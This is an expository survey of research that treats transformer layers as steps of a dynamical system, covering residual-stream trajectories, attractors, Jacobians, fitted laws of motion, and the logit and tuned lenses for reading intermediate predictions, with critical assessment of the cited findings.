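# The transformer residual stream as a dynamical system over depth

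## What does it mean to treat layers as steps in time?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It represents a text as a row of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Each layer of the network adds something to every vector and passes the result to the next layer. The residual stream of a word or fragment is its vector as it changes from the first layer to the last.

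A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that gives the next state from the present one. For example, the state could be the size of an insect population, and the rule would give next year's size from this year's. A stack of layers fits this definition if depth takes the place of time, with the vectors as the state and each layer as the rule for one step. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, borrowed this approach from neuroscience, where researchers treat the joint activity of many neurons as a single state that changes over time. They acknowledge that transformers lack the built-in time of recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. Treating depth as time is a choice of description, and it is useful to the extent that it helps researchers predict or explain what transformers do.

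### The update equation

Each token, or fragment of text, starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears repeatedly in this literature, the list has 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers.

A layer has two halves. The first, attention, moves information between tokens using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head compares the token's vector with itself and with the vectors of earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and outputs a weighted mix of information from those positions. The second half, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length.

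Neither half replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, first attention and then the MLP, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field. Together the two additions give the equation on which the dynamical reading rests:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Here h(l) stands for the vectors that enter layer l, and the update f_l(h(l)) is everything the layer adds to them. The update is f_l(h) = Attention_l(h) + MLP_l(h + Attention_l(h)), because the MLP works on vectors that attention has already changed.

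Applying the equation at every layer makes the residual stream the sum of the embedding and every update so far. Whatever layer 3 adds is still part of the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) preferred the name "residual stream" to the older "embedding" partly because the stream is this kind of sum, and they describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

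Most papers leave layer normalisation out of the equation. This step usually rescales the vector to a standard size before each half of a layer. Barez and colleagues omit it because, for a fixed input, it does little more than multiply the vector by a number, and the neighbouring weights can absorb the rest. That works well for analysing a single run of the model but less well for studying stability, because a disturbance to the vector also changes the number. Normalisation therefore belongs inside f_l when the model is treated as a dynamical system. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) analysed the parts of a layer one by one and found that attention and the MLP enlarge disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connection counteract the growth.

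### A one-number example

The main terms are easiest to see in a system whose state is a single number. Suppose each step halves the number and adds 1, so x becomes 0.5x + 1. If the state starts at 10, it moves to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and then 2.25. If it starts at 0, it moves to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and then 1.875. If it starts at 2, it stays at 2.

The state is everything needed to compute the next step, which here is just x, and the sequence of states is a trajectory. The number 2 is a fixed point because the rule maps it to itself. It is also an attractor, which is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and stay close to. Here the set contains only the number 2, and every starting value leads to it, but an attractor can also be a cycle or something more complicated.

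The rule is also a contraction, meaning it brings any two states closer together. States that start at 10 and 0 are 5 apart after one step and 2.5 apart after two. The distance halves at each step because the rule's derivative is one half, so changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by 0.005. When the state is a vector, the derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one output number changes with one input number.

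Not every fixed point attracts nearby states. The rule 1.5x − 1 also leaves 2 unchanged, but a start at 2.1 moves to 2.15, then 2.225, and keeps moving away. The general test, given in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), uses the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the fixed point. These are the factors by which the matrix scales certain directions. If all of them have absolute value below 1, nearby states move towards the fixed point.

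The first rule also fits the form of the transformer equation, since 0.5x + 1 equals x + (1 − 0.5x). The update, 1 − 0.5x, shrinks as x approaches 2 and is zero at 2. A fixed point of a residual layer is likewise a state to which the layer adds nothing. The rule's derivative is the sum of 1 from the old value and −0.5 from the update. For a real layer, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, similarly write the Jacobian as the identity matrix plus the derivative of the update. A layer therefore contracts only if its update brings states closer together, and a small update does not guarantee this. Under the rule x + 0.01x, for example, updates near zero are tiny, but every trajectory except the one at zero moves away from zero.

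An attractor is also defined by what happens as the number of steps grows without limit, but a transformer has a finite number of layers. If the rule shrank distances by a factor of 0.95 instead of 0.5, about a fifth of the original distance would remain after 32 steps. Farid puts the depth of these models at 6 to about 100 layers and concludes that concepts such as attractors need finite-time versions before they apply.

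### What belongs to the state

The full state of a transformer at a given layer is the set of residual-stream vectors of all tokens, which for 100 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B means 409,600 numbers. One token's path is not a closed system, because attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. Computing the hundredth token's vector at layer 11 requires the layer-10 vectors of that token and the 99 before it. Two texts could therefore give that token the same vector at layer 10 and different vectors at layer 11. Since a token receives information only from itself and earlier positions, the first token is the only one whose path depends on itself alone.

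Researchers nonetheless tend to follow a single token, often the last, because its final vector determines the prediction of the next token. In this field, "trajectory" usually means the sequence of vectors that one token has from the first layer to the last, which is only part of the path that the full state takes.

How much this matters depends on the measurement. Fernando and Guitchounts computed their Jacobians by passing the last token's vector from real text through an isolated copy of each layer, with no other tokens present. An attention head must then give that token its full weight, whereas in the original text it could have spread the weight over earlier tokens too. The resulting 4,096 by 4,096 matrices are exact for the isolated layer, but they only approximate how the same layer responds to a disturbance in running text. The accuracy of that approximation can't be determined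 from the isolated calculation.

### Different rules at every step

The subscript l in f_l indicates that the rule can change from step to step, as it does in a standard transformer, where every layer has its own weights. Mathematicians call such a system non-autonomous. An autonomous system applies the same rule at every step, as in the one-number example and in looped transformers, which run one group of layers repeatedly.

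Suppose the rule is first "halve and add 1", then "halve and add 3", then "halve and subtract 2". A start at 10 goes to 6, 6 and 1. A start at 0 goes to 1, 3.5 and −0.25. The two trajectories draw together, from 10 apart to 1.25 apart, because every rule is a contraction. But they don't settle at a fixed point, because the three rules have different ones (2, 6 and −4) and each rule acts only once. Contraction is therefore still meaningful when the layers differ, but "the fixed point of the model" no longer has a plain meaning. For this sort of reason, researchers usually qualify the word "attractor" when they apply it to depth. Fernando and Guitchounts, for example, describe the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B as showing "attractor-like dynamics".

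Training and generation are also described as dynamics. In training, the state is the set of weights, and each step is one optimiser update. In generation, the state is the text so far, and each step appends a token and runs the whole stack again. Farid describes depth, generation and training as three nested clocks: each step of generation contains a full pass through the layers, and training changes the map that the other two apply. Jaca and colleagues distinguish a "vertical" trajectory, which follows one token up through the layers, from a "horizontal" one, which stays at one layer and follows the newest token as the text grows. Their evidence for chaos comes largely from horizontal trajectories. Similarly, a model stuck repeating a phrase has reached something like an attractor in generation, but this isn't evidence that its residual stream settles with depth.

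### Circuits, the other way to explain a model

Most work on the inner mechanisms of transformers uses a different vocabulary. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph. It consists of components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and the connections that carry information between them, which jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by removing or replacing its components and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

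The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Suppose that token B followed token A earlier in a text, and that A has just appeared again. In an early layer, one head has copied into B's residual stream the information that A came before it. In a later layer, a second head, working at the new A, gives most of its attention to positions that contain this information. It then copies B into the new A's stream, which makes B a more likely prediction. The circuit needs two layers because the second head uses what the first has added. It works for any A and B, even in repeated strings of random tokens. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) removed induction heads from several open models. This substantially reduced the models' preference for the token that had followed an earlier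 occurrence of the current one, while removing random heads did not have the same effect.

The importance of this circuit in large models is less certain than its mechanism. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, though they rated their evidence for large models as correlational. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as a separate group of heads that encode the task was left in place. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. On that measure, induction heads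 mattered more than the task-encoding heads in all but the smallest models.

When an induction head acts, the vector of the second A turns in a direction that favours B. The trajectory shows at which layer this happens and how large the turn is, but not that the information came from B's position or that an earlier head had prepared it. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), which itself relies on such trajectories, says more generally that the motion "under-determines the computation". Elhage and colleagues went further and decided that the residual stream is not the fundamental object to study, since it is only the sum of what many components contribute. Fernando and Guitchounts, however, point out that a list of components does not show how a disturbance grows, shrinks or turns as it passes through the later layers, which is a question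 about dynamics.

### Facts, approximations and analogies

Dynamical claims about transformers can be measured facts, useful approximations or only analogies. The size of an update at a given layer is a measured fact. Treating one token's path as closed, as if it depended only on that token's own state, is an approximation whose accuracy depends on how much the other tokens contribute. In a model whose 32 layers each apply a different map once, calling a region of the residual stream an attractor is only an analogy until someone specifies what has to stay close to what, and for how many layers.

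Papers can move from a mathematical claim to an empirical one within a few lines. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi and colleagues (2026) start from the update equation, call it mathematically equivalent to one step of Euler's method for solving a differential equation, and infer that the layers trace a continuous trajectory. The equivalence is arithmetic, but the continuous trajectory also depends on how smoothly the updates vary from layer to layer, an assumption that only measurement can support.

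Farid labels the correspondences between dynamical concepts and language models as proved, measured or conjectured, but "proved" means proved for a simplified model, which may not describe the model in use. One proved result is that tokens under idealised attention gather into clusters as depth grows. Farid checked this in GPT-2, an older 12-layer model from OpenAI, with a score that reaches 1 when all token vectors point the same way. With random weights, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, much as the theory predicts. With the trained weights, it began at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

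## How does a token's representation move from layer to layer?

A token's trajectory through Llama 3.1 8B has 33 points, one for the embedding and one for the output of each layer. Researchers summarise this path with a few measures, and it can seem to speed up or slow down depending on which measure they choose.

### Measures of motion

Let h(l) be one token's vector as it enters layer l, and let u(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) be the update it receives there. Five measures cover most of the literature:

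- the norm, ‖h(l)‖, which is the length of the vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries)
- the step length, ‖u(l)‖, which some papers call velocity
- the angle between successive states, whose cosine is h(l)·h(l+1) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖)
- the angle between successive updates, whose cosine is u(l−1)·u(l) / (‖u(l−1)‖ ‖u(l)‖)
- the dimension, usually the number of principal components that account for a chosen share of the variance, such as 95%

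The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ranked by how widely a set of points spreads along them. Counting them gives the dimension of the flat space that holds the points, so a circle counts as two-dimensional even though one number fixes a position on it. Researchers usually pool many trajectories for this count, so it describes the whole set of states more than any single path.

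Suppose a state moves from (10, 0) to (20, 1), then (40, 3), then (80, 7). The steps are about 10, 20 and 40 long, while the direction of the state turns by 2.9 degrees, then 1.4, then 0.7. All three updates point the same way, so the angle between successive updates is zero. The state is accelerating if we measure step length, but has almost stopped if we measure the change in its direction. In contrast, a state at (1, 0) that receives the update (0, 1) takes a step of only length 1 but turns by 45 degrees.

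In a transformer, the direction of a token's state is usually more informative than its length, because layer normalisation removes the length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that a layer's computation depends far more on the direction of the stream than on its scale. An update exactly parallel to the state leaves the next layer's normalised input for that token essentially unchanged, but it lengthens the state, so later updates of a given size turn it less.

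Angles also need a baseline, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) compares real trajectories with artificial ones that have the same step lengths but random directions. It uses BERT-family models, which read text in both directions instead of predicting the next token. In the 12-layer BERT, 1,055 of 1,100 angles between successive updates were between 80 and 100 degrees. In the 24-layer version, 1,667 of 2,300 were in that range and most of the rest were below 80 degrees, whereas the angles in the random paths were almost never outside the range.

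They also divided the length of each path by the straight-line distance between its ends. For N perpendicular steps of equal length, this ratio is √N, or about 3.5 for 12 steps. The ratio averaged 3.4 for their random paths and 5.3 for the paths through the 12-layer BERT, so the real updates partly cancel one another. Di Sipio and colleagues take this as evidence that the tokens move through a curved space, but updates that partly cancel give the same ratio in a flat space. BERT also normalises after each addition, which keeps the states at a similar length and makes a long path likely to double back.

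### Why the stream grows

In models that normalise the input to each half-layer, such as GPT-2 and Llama, the norm grows with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls this well known and lists several designs that curb it. The reason lies in how lengths add:

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

If updates have no tendency to point along the state or against it, the middle term averages zero and the squared lengths add. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this to show that L independent updates of length 1 produce a norm of about √L. After 100 updates the norm is about 10, and one more perpendicular update turns the state by about 6 degrees. The norm grows faster when updates point partly along the state. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), early in training the norm can grow roughly in proportion to the number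 of layers. Norms also differ between tokens, and since normalisation discards the difference, the same update turns a token with an unusually long vector less than it turns others.

A model could compensate by making its later updates larger. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how far Llama 3.1 70B does so, using ten school mathematics problems. The size of an update relative to the stream held steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few. At about the same midpoint, the cosine between update and state changed from mostly negative to positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing what the stream contains and a positive one as strengthening it. They acknowledge that this interpretation misses any new information a layer writes at the same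 time. The later updates are therefore relatively small, and part of each one lengthens the state without changing its direction.

### Llama 3.1 8B, one half-layer at a time

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded the last token's vector before every attention step and every MLP step, which gave 64 half-layers per passage. For each of the vector's 4,096 coordinates, they correlated the values at one half-layer with the values at the next across the 1,000 passages. The correlations exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth.

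They found this continuity unexpected because the residual stream has no preferred axes, so one could rotate the axes and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. But the residual connection copies every coordinate forward whichever axes one chooses, so the high correlations show mainly that updates are smaller than the state they are added to. If an update is uncorrelated with the state, and its standard deviation across texts is a fraction s of the state's, the correlation between the state before and after the update is 1/√(1 + s²), which is still 0.8 when s is 0.75.

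Step length stayed roughly constant in the early layers and grew fastest in the last third, which Fernando and Guitchounts describe as acceleration. The cosine between successive states rose with depth, so the vector turned less at each successive step. The steps could lengthen while the turns shrank because the norm was growing too, as in the two-dimensional example. Attention steps changed the vector less than MLP steps did. In later layers, fewer principal components accounted for the same share of variance, although a few coordinates that grow very large can produce that result on their own.

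Fernando and Guitchounts also found that mutual information, which measures any kind of statistical dependence, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. This result is harder to interpret because, for Gaussian variables, mutual information equals −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, and so should have risen too. They suggest that nonlinear relationships give way to simpler linear ones. Their estimation method may also contribute to the drop, because its formula sums probability densities, which shrink as activations spread out.

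### Do single coordinates trace orbits?

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate's slope, its rate of change with depth, against its value. The resulting curve made 10.74 turns on average. They compared this to unstable periodic orbits. A periodic orbit is a trajectory that returns to its starting state and repeats, and it is unstable if nearby trajectories move away from it.

However, any fluctuating quantity tends to move clockwise when its slope is plotted against its value, whatever causes the fluctuation. Points in the upper half move right because a positive slope means the value is rising, and points in the lower half move left because the value is falling. A share price's daily change plotted against the price would show the same pattern.

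Fernando and Guitchounts counted turns by adding up the changes in direction between successive segments of the plotted line and dividing by a full turn. A random walk, in which a coordinate changes by an independent Gaussian amount at each half-layer, shows how many turns to expect by chance. If the slope is estimated from the points on either side, as standard numerical software does, and the slope axis is suitably rescaled, each segment tends to point a quarter-turn clockwise from the previous one, with a correlation of 1/√2. The average change in direction is a quarter-turn multiplied by that correlation, or 1/(4√2) ≈ 0.18 of a full turn. The 64 points give 62 changes in direction and hence about 11 turns. Estimating the slope from the next point alone gives about 8.

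The count for Llama is therefore about what a random walk would produce. Fernando and Guitchounts instead shuffled the order of the layers as their control and found about zero turns. Shuffling breaks the link between a point's slope and the next point's value, so it would also remove the turning from a random walk. Their shorter conference paper from the same year omits the orbits. In their 2026 paper, they call the coordinates "bookkeeping channels" and look instead for rotation in each layer's Jacobian, whose eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of axes.

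### Fitting a law of motion

If the motion is regular, a simple equation should predict where a state goes next. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into passages of 50 tokens and followed the last token of each through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The trajectories formed a bundle around a common path. At every layer, Sarfati and colleagues found the bundle's principal directions and its spread along each of them. Their prediction for a state τ layers after layer t is

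x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ)

From right to left, R(t)ᵀ expresses the state in the principal directions of layer t, Λ stretches each component by the growth in the bundle's spread, and R(t+τ) rotates the result into the principal directions of layer t+τ. The remainder, w, behaves like Gaussian noise with mean zero and a variance that grows by about 20% per layer. The model's forward pass is deterministic, so this noise represents everything the formula leaves out, including the other tokens.

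A linear classifier was 46% to 61% accurate at telling predicted positions from true ones, where guessing would give 50%. This tests the cloud's shape more than individual predictions. By construction, the formula gives the predicted cloud the same spread in every direction as the real one, but a token's predicted position can still be far from its true one.

Comparisons with untrained networks are more informative. When all the weights were random, the trajectories followed nearly straight, parallel lines and the remainder was no longer Gaussian. When Sarfati and colleagues reset only layers 13 to 24, the trajectories moved through the trained half and then only diffused around the point they had reached. The formula also worked for Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, except at the last layer of Mistral and both Llama 3.2 models.

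At each layer, the token paths lie mostly in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full space. Sarfati and colleagues kept only the leading principal directions after each layer and measured the effect on the next-token prediction. With 256 of the 1,024 directions, the prediction diverged from the original by about 10% of the usual divergence between predictions for unrelated passages. But the leading directions rotate with depth, so no single 256-dimensional subspace contains the whole path.

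### A bent cloud in 16 dimensions

The formula of Sarfati and colleagues is linear by design. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested that assumption on two small open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Quemy averaged the trajectories to get one for each token in the vocabulary. The trajectory for "dog", for example, is the average over all positions where "dog" comes next, such as "the" in "he walked the dog" and "her" in "she fed her dog". Pythia-160M gave 25,268 of these average trajectories, each with 13 points.

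Quemy then fitted two kinds of rule for the drift, the predictable part of each step. An affine rule multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A quadratic rule also uses products of pairs of coordinates. To make the fits manageable, Quemy first reduced the 768 dimensions to 16 principal components. On tokens kept out of the fit, the quadratic rule did better than the affine rule at all 12 steps of Pythia-160M and all 24 steps of Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, it explained a median of 83% of the variance in the steps, against 69% for the affine rule.

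Most of that advantage comes from the reduction to 16 dimensions, which can make a linear rule look nonlinear. Suppose a state has two coordinates, x and y, and a layer applies the linear rule of adding y to x. If the real states all lie on the curve y = x², an observer who sees only x will find that x becomes x + x², which looks like a quadratic rule. The quadratic term comes from how the states are distributed. If they had a Gaussian distribution instead, the average y for each x would lie on a straight line and the rule would still look linear.

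Quemy checked for this effect with an artificial flow that was affine in all 768 dimensions. Applying this flow to the real states and viewing the result in 16 dimensions reproduced 88% of the quadratic rule's advantage. The quadratic rule had no wins when the flow was applied to a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance.

Some nonlinearity remains at full width. The best affine rule missed 3.4% of the step for the average trajectories and a median of 17% for 64,000 individual states. Averaging over contexts cancels much of what a layer does differently in each one, so an affine rule describes the average path of "dog" much better than the path of "dog" in any particular context.

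### Descent, circulation and persistent differences

Layers in Pythia-160M do not, in general, push states towards the regions where most states lie. If they did, every step would make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction in which density rises, even if the push were stronger in some directions than in others. Quemy tested this condition and found that essentially every token met it in artificial flows that do move states towards denser regions. In Pythia-160M, 48% of tokens met it, compared with 49% when Quemy paired each step with the density direction of a different token.

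Quemy also tested whether the drift descends some other landscape, and the best fit accounted for 55% to 96% of what the quadratic rule explained, depending on the layer. The remaining 4% to 45% circulates, which no landscape can produce. Viewing the drift in only 16 dimensions inflates this share too, since an artificial flow with no circulation at full width still showed between 1% and 23%. This circulation is a pattern in the steps of many tokens at one layer, and is unrelated to the turns that Fernando and Guitchounts counted along single coordinates.

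Quemy also simulated whole trajectories by starting tokens at their real first state and applying the fitted rule with fresh noise 12 times. The simulated tokens bunched together, with only 0.53 of the real spread in the middle of the network. This is probably because a real token's deviation from the rule persists from layer to layer, while the simulation draws a new one each time. Twelve steps of length 1 in the same direction move a state by 12, but twelve in random directions move it by only about 3.5. When each simulated token instead used the sequence of deviations from one real token, the spread was between 0.93 and 1.19 of the true value until the final step. Much of what the fitted rule treats as noise is therefore lasting information about the token and its context, which 16 coordinates of an average state leave out.

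### An oscillation along the text

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports a "universal oscillatory signature" in two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The average cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 in law, science, code and mathematics, so each step, on average, partly reversed the one before. This seems incompatible with a smooth path. Anderson attributes the reversals to attention and the MLP pulling in opposing directions.

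Anderson, however, recorded only the final layer, so the steps run from one generated token to the next rather than through the layers. Jaca and colleagues call this kind of path horizontal. Attention and the MLP alternate many times within each step.

A value of −0.4 also does not require an oscillating mechanism. If successive states were unrelated points a, b and c, the steps b − a and c − b would share b with opposite signs, and their cosine would average −0.5. If each state had a correlation of 0.2 with the one before it, and depended on earlier states only through that one, the cosine would be −0.4. Neighbouring tokens are often different words, so weakly related final states would not be surprising. The result does not measure the path through depth, so that path could still be smooth.

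### Axes, scale and averages

Rotating the axes leaves the model unchanged, so findings about norms, step lengths, angles and principal components do not depend on the choice of axes, though findings about single coordinates can. Quemy's division of the drift into descent and circulation stays the same under a rotation but not under a stretch along one axis, because the downhill direction depends on how one measures distance. Neither change affects whether a rule is affine, as long as no coordinates are dropped.

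Normalising every state to length 1 has a larger effect. It turns the acceleration in Llama 3.1 8B into a slowdown, because the angle between successive states shrinks with depth. A token's direction is also steadier than its norm. Quemy ranked tokens by the angle between their state and the average direction of all tokens, and the ranks at the first and last layers had a correlation of 0.76 in Pythia-160M. For ranks by norm, the correlation was −0.17 in the same model but 0.47 in Pythia-410M.

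Trajectories cluster around a common path, but this path is an average and carries little information about any particular text. When Sarfati and colleagues gave GPT-2 sequences of random tokens, the trajectories followed a path close to that of real language, though a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. They suggest that a text's meaning lies in how its trajectory deviates from the common path, although their equation treats these deviations as noise.

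## Do layers refine one prediction step by step?

A common account is that a transformer forms a rough prediction early and each later layer improves it. This idea, called iterative refinement, comes from residual networks for images, which also add each update to a running state.

### Origins in image networks

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that a group of successive layers estimates one set of features. The first layer gives a rough estimate, and the others improve it without changing what it represents. Removing a single layer from a residual network usually does little harm, which fits this proposal better than researchers' earlier assumption that each layer of a deep network computes a new and more abstract representation, such as edges, then shapes, then objects.

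They turned this into a condition that they could test. Let A be the value towards which a feature is converging, and a(k) its value after block k, the image network's counterpart of a layer. If every block estimates the same feature, the errors should average zero over many images:

E[a(k) − A] = 0

If two successive blocks estimate the same features with an average error of zero, the average update between them must also be zero. Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer network whose blocks form four groups. The average error was close to zero in the first three groups, but the fourth group's estimates were too low. Within each group, the spread of the errors shrank from block to block, which they took as a sign of convergence.

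The shrinking spread is weak evidence of refinement. Nobody knows the true value of a learned feature, so the natural stand-in for A is the group's last output. The error at block k is then the negative of the sum of the remaining updates. That sum has fewer terms near the end, so its spread would shrink even if the updates were random.

### Updates that lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a direction. Let L(h) be the loss, a measure of error, when the network's final classifier reads the state h directly. The gradient ∇L lists the derivative of L with respect to each entry of h. If an update f changes entry i by a small amount, the loss changes by about that amount times the i-th derivative. Adding up the entries gives

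L(h + f) ≈ L(h) + f·∇L(h)

For example, if the update is (−0.1, 0.05) and the gradient is (3, 1), the loss changes by about −0.3 + 0.05 = −0.25. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the update's length, so it works best for small updates. Applying it at every block gives

L(final state) ≈ L(first state) + the sum of f·∇L over all blocks

Training lowers the left-hand side, and therefore the sum, but it doesn't force every term to be negative. A block can raise the loss, measured by applying the classifier at that point, if its output helps a later block lower the loss by more. Whether each block makes progress therefore has to be measured.

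Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between update and gradient in four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The cosine was negative on average at every block, and most negative in the higher ones. In two of the networks, however, the first few blocks changed the state drastically, with updates up to twice as long as the state. The researchers concluded that early blocks tend to build representations and later ones to refine them. Much of the refinement concerned borderline images, where a shift of less than 10% in probability would make a wrong classification right or a right one wrong. The next block often corrected the classification of these images. On test images, though, the loss rose after the last block.

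Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers, using about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. Even such small cosines can be far larger than chance would produce, because the researchers treated 2,048 tokens with 4,096 numbers each as one vector of 8.4 million dimensions. For random vectors of that size, only 5% of cosines fell below −0.0006.

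Even so, a cosine of −0.05 means that only 5% of the update's length points down the gradient. The rest may carry information for later layers or other tokens, or have no effect on the prediction. The negative sign also doesn't prove that layers refine particular predictions, since a layer that added the same helpful constant to every token would also have a negative cosine.

### Two ways to read an intermediate prediction

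To see whether a prediction improves with depth, researchers need to read one from a state that the model has not finished processing. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, does this by applying the model's final output step early:

1. Take a token's vector after layer l and apply the model's final normalisation.
2. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.
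3. Apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2, these predictions approach the final one fairly steadily.

But later layers may add a similar large vector to every token, and the output step may depend on it. Layers can also represent the same information in different directions. Belrose and colleagues found that in two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens so strongly that the KL divergence between its average prediction and the model's was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match, and it was only 0.0068 bits between the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. The lens's bias also conflicts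 with the idea of a steadily improving estimate, because an estimate that only becomes more precise should be right on average from the start. This is the condition of Greff and colleagues applied to predictions.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects the state before reading it. Each layer has its own matrix A(l) and vector b(l):

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A(l)h + b(l))

With the model's weights fixed, training adjusts A(l) and b(l) to bring the reading at layer l as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The vector b(l) makes up for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A(l) translates between the directions that different layers use. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its predictions of the next token improved with depth. It also seems to use information that affects the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions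 whose removal most affected the lens tended to be those whose removal most affected the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The tuned lens has its own weakness, because it is trained to predict what the remaining layers will do. A correct answer at layer 10 shows that a simple map can extract the answer from the state, but the model may not have computed it yet. If the state contains nothing useful, the best prediction is the overall frequency of each token, so the top token would be the same every time, perhaps "the", even if its probability were only 5%.

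### A settled choice that flips

Refinement could mean that the state, the predicted distribution or the top token settles with depth. If the state's direction stopped changing, the logit lens distribution and its top token would stop changing too. The reverse doesn't hold, because the probabilities can shift without changing the top token, and the state can move without changing the probabilities. In models such as Llama 3.1 8B, the state doesn't settle, since its steps grow longer with depth even though its direction changes less.

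Suppose a model has five layers and only two candidates for the next token, A and B. The gap is A's logit minus B's, and A's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)).

| After layer | Gap | Probability of A | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 27% | B |
| 2 | 0.5 | 62% | A |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | A |
| 4 | 2.2 | 90% | A |
| 5 | −0.3 | 43% | B |

After layer 4, A has been the top token for three layers and its probability has almost stopped changing, yet the model outputs B. Saturation, the point after which the top token no longer changes, comes only at layer 5. There is no way to know this without running the last layer, which is a problem for methods that stop a model early.

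The state may also have moved a long way between layers 3 and 4. The unembedding matrix scores the two tokens using the vectors w_A and w_B, so the gap between their scores is the dot product of the normalised state with w_A − w_B. Movement at right angles to w_A − w_B leaves the gap unchanged, apart from the effect of normalisation. A short step along w_A − w_B can change which token scores higher.

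The measured saturation point also depends on the lens. Belrose and colleagues tested whether questions that saturate at later layers in Pythia 12B also took the model longer to learn during training. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

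Averaging over tokens can also make progress look more gradual than it is. If the predictions for 30 tokens in a 30-layer model each jumped from wrong to right at a different layer, average accuracy would rise steadily even though no single prediction improved gradually.

### Common tokens first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B predicting the next token in Wikipedia text, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. In Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens was the top prediction more than 75% of the time after the first layer, but only 33% of the time after the last. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. When the top prediction after the first layer was a rare token, later layers replaced it almost every time. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

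They checked whether the lens was biased towards common tokens. On average, the lens gave common tokens about the same probability at early layers as the model does at its final layer. They also retrained the lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers.

These checks make a simple training bias unlikely, but they don't show that the first layer produces a guess. A lens must output a distribution even when the state contains no prediction. If it defaulted to overall token frequencies, its average probabilities would match the final ones, which is the match Gupta and colleagues found. The early "guesses" may therefore mean only that the model has no prediction yet.

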